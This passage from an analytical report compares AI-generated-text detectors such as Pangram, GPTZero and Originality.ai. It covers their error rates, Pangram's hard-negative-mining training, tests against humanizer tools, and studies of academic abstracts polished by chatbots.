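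| Detector | Machine texts missed, lowest and highest of four generators |
|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8% to 23.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% |
| Open RoBERTa | 99.7% to 99.9% |

GPTZero's 100% miss rate at a 0.5% cap on false positives makes it look worse than it is. It gave about 14 human passages scores above 0.9, as high as those of most machine texts, and its false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. It could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. With a 1% cap, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of machine texts. Users who need a very low false positive rate can't get one by adjusting GPTZero's threshold, but they can by adjusting Pangram's.

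The sample is also too small to test the 0.01% cap that Jabarian and Imas try, a limit they don't discuss. With 1,992 passages, that cap allows only a fifth of one error. Even Pangram's zero errors at the 0.5 threshold are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.15%.

### How Pangram trains its detector

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the classifier as a slightly modified transformer and credit its accuracy mainly to the training data. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, including 15 million reviews and 7 million books but only 23,000 pieces of student writing. They set aside 4 million of the documents to measure false positives.

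For each human training text, they have a language model write a *synthetic mirror*, a machine text on the same topic and of the same length. For an essay, they ask the model for a suitable title and then for an essay with that title and the original word count. Sometimes they also give it the original's opening sentences. The timetable passage in the first section is close to a mirror of the sandwich passage, since both have 28 words and start with "The bus was late." This matching stops the network from using subject or length as a clue. Baidya and colleagues tried to remove such clues from HC3 with their 20% rule.

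Training then goes in rounds:

1. Train the network on 360,000 texts, human and mirror.
2. Run it over the rest of the human pool and collect the texts that it wrongly labels as machine-written.
3. Add up to 80,000 of these errors to the training set, with a new mirror for each.
4. Train again, and repeat until the network stops improving.

Emi and Spero call this *hard negative mining*. They turned to it because adding random texts had stopped improving accuracy, which levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of text and did not rise above 98% even with a million examples in total. Most texts are easy to classify, and a network learns almost nothing from a text it already gets right. Mady and colleagues similarly found that a sixfold larger training set raised detection on RAID by only half a point.

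Mining, which chooses better training examples, lowered the false positive rate on the reserved human texts from 2.29% to 0.02%. Emi and Spero compared two versions of the same detector, so this result is the best evidence in their report on whether its accuracy comes from architecture or data.

The size of the human pool matters because the errors used for training become rare. At an error rate of 2.29%, a pool of 24 million texts yields about 550,000 errors. At 0.02%, it still yields 4,800, while a pool of 100,000 would yield 20. The network trains on far fewer texts than the pool contains. Each round adds at most 160,000 to the training set, so it would take about seven rounds to reach the 1.55 million that Mady and colleagues used.

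These figures come from the company and describe text of the same types as the training texts. To test the detector on unfamiliar material, Emi and Spero left all email out of training and ran it on the emails of the energy company Enron. It flagged 0.8% of them, 40 times the headline rate but lower than the 2% or more of its competitors. Emi and Spero also give a rate of 0.00% for email in a table, again for a detector that had not trained on any, and don't explain the difference. A school whose essays are unlike Pangram's 23,000 pieces of student writing could see a rate closer to 0.8% than to 0.02%.

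*One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a later comparison with a similar result for humanized text, which is machine text disguised as human writing. Pangram's baseline model caught 73% of these texts, a version called "Humanizers" caught 94%, and GPTZero caught 35%. The name "Humanizers" suggests that Pangram had added humanized texts to that version's training data.

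### What the vendors disclose

*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) again describes a transformer-style network adapted for classification. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text, which would make it the closest of the three products to a feature-based detector. Emi and Spero attribute that design to GPTZero's original version, so the current one may well use more than these features. Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on a large labelled collection, which could be either a feature-based classifier or a transformer. Only Pangram's results can therefore count as evidence about transformers.

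### New generators and imitated authors

Even a large training set goes out of date. When it released version 3.3 in May, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The update was meant to fix this.

Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2 in July 2026, together with GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine texts from two kinds of prompt. One gave the model five passages by an author and asked for something new in the same style. The other was only a basic request on the same topic, such as for a short story about a lost dog.

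| Detector | Human texts flagged | Basic request: missed | Imitated author: missed | Imitated scientist: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors missed AI text more often when the model was asked to imitate an author than when it was given a plain request, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote this way. Xia and colleagues' academic detectors also did worst when the prompt contained human examples to copy, so more training data hasn't removed this weakness. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

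The zero false positives are encouraging, but with 495 passages the true rate could still be 0.6%, and five passages by one author are not independent tests. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were on fiction.

Pangram claims far better figures for version 4, which followed in the summer. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports one false positive per 24,000 documents and a detection rate of 98.8% on text from 13 humanizers. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* gives the underlying measurement as 41 false positives (0.0041%) in a million English samples from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The sample is large enough to make the rate precise for web pages, but it doesn't establish the rate for school essays. The Decoder gives the price as $0.05 per 100 words, or $0.20 for a 400-word essay, many times what it costs to run RoBERTa.

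An independent test in November 2026 partly supports this. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), version 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and caught 96.7% of the fully machine-written ones.

### Abstracts that a chatbot has polished

The strongest contrary evidence concerns text that both a human and a machine helped produce. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: a rewrite from the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article for context, and a new abstract written from the article. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored all the texts at a threshold of 0.5, before and after processing by the humanizer Undetectable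 AI.

| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Newly written from the article, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three machine versions after the humanizer, 2023–2025 | 3.4% | 3.9% |

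Karr and colleagues point out that flags on recent originals can't count as false positives, because some of the scholars may have used a chatbot. The flag rate varies by field, from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology for Pangram. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests that the detectors are more likely to flag scholarly writing. But their correlations pool the originals with the rewrites, so the link may simply reflect Gemini using more of those words. Neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. If scholarly style alone were enough to trigger a flag, some of those abstracts should have been flagged, so chatbot use is the more likely explanation for much of the recent rise.

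The two detectors often disagreed. Karr and colleagues measure this with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 2013–2015 texts, kappa between Pangram and GPTZero was 0.50. Pangram flagged about 60% of the texts and GPTZero 42%, so they would agree on 48% by chance, but they agreed on about 74%. Pangram alone flagged about 22% of the texts, and GPTZero alone flagged under 4%. The two products therefore differ mostly in how much machine rewriting a text needs before they flag it. After the humanizer was applied, both detectors missed nearly everything and kappa fell to 0.20.

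That near-total failure is hard to reconcile with the Chicago result, in which Pangram caught at least 95% of humanized texts. The two studies used different humanizers and different versions of Pangram. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, and the average length grew from 180 words to 229, so some may no longer have been usable. Pangram's figure for version 4 is an average over 13 humanizers, so one of them could still evade detection.

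### Two labels for the same text

The polished abstracts raise the same labelling dispute as Perrone and Romano's rewritten human texts. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older abstracts. This is its detection rate if they are labelled "machine", or the share of honest authors at risk of an accusation if they are labelled "human". Karr and colleagues report both readings, and warn in an appendix against comparing the 64% with the miss rate after humanizing as if both were the same kind of error.

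Their summary nevertheless concludes that honest editing with AI carries a higher risk of punishment than evading detection with a humanizer. This holds for a school that permits such editing but punishes students on the detector score alone. The evidence is weaker for light correction, because the prompt told Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. A student who asks only for spelling corrections gets much less machine wording.

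Pangram's scoring adds to the confusion. According to eesel AI, version 4 calculates its assistance score as

P(machine-generated) + 0.5 × P(machine-assisted)

A text scores 0.5 if the detector classifies it with full confidence as written by a person with a chatbot's help, or if it gives equal probability to purely human and purely machine writing. Karr and colleagues used 0.5 as the cutoff for version 3.2. If that version computed its score in a similar way, text confidently classified as assisted would fall exactly at the cutoff, and the separate label for assisted text would have been a fairer test than the score.

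Even the newer version, Pangram 4, can classify a person's draft as AI-written after a chatbot has polished it. Science and Technology Daily's *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes a test by the journal *Nature* on a text by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. Vicario wrote the draft, had a chatbot polish it, and edited it again. An older Pangram rated it 100% AI, and Pangram 4 rated it 96%. The company explained that it scores a text segment by segment, so the percentage measures how much of the text resembles machine writing.

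*Nature* also found that a passage could score differently on its own than inside the full article. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a few small trials in which version 4.1 put identical sentences in a different category when the surrounding text changed. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 manuscripts before and after professional human editing and finds that some of its 13 detectors scored the edited versions higher and others scored them lower.

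### Would features gain as much from mining?

None of the feature-based classifiers in the earlier sections drew on a pool of human text close in size to Pangram's. NEULIF trained on 16,000 essays. The PAN entry that used stylistic features from spaCy came closest, adding about half a million texts, and placed 15th. That is more than the 360,000 texts Pangram started with, but the team had not selected them for difficulty, and Emi and Spero's transformer also stopped improving when it trained on random texts.

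The gap between Pangram and a classifier like NEULIF therefore reflects both the type of detector and the way training examples were chosen, and these results don't show how much each contributes. Mining might improve a feature-based classifier a good deal, though probably less than it improves a transformer. Mirrors match the human text in length and subject, so a careful student's essay and its mirror can have nearly the same values for all 68 features. Adding both to the training set with opposite labels would then teach the classifier little, while a transformer could still find a difference in the wording.

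Someone with a similar pool could test this with little compute. At spaCy's speed of 40 ms per 400-word text, extracting features from 24 million texts would take one processor about 11 days and would only have to be done once. Each round of mining would then need only the small classifier, whereas a transformer has to process the whole pool again every time.
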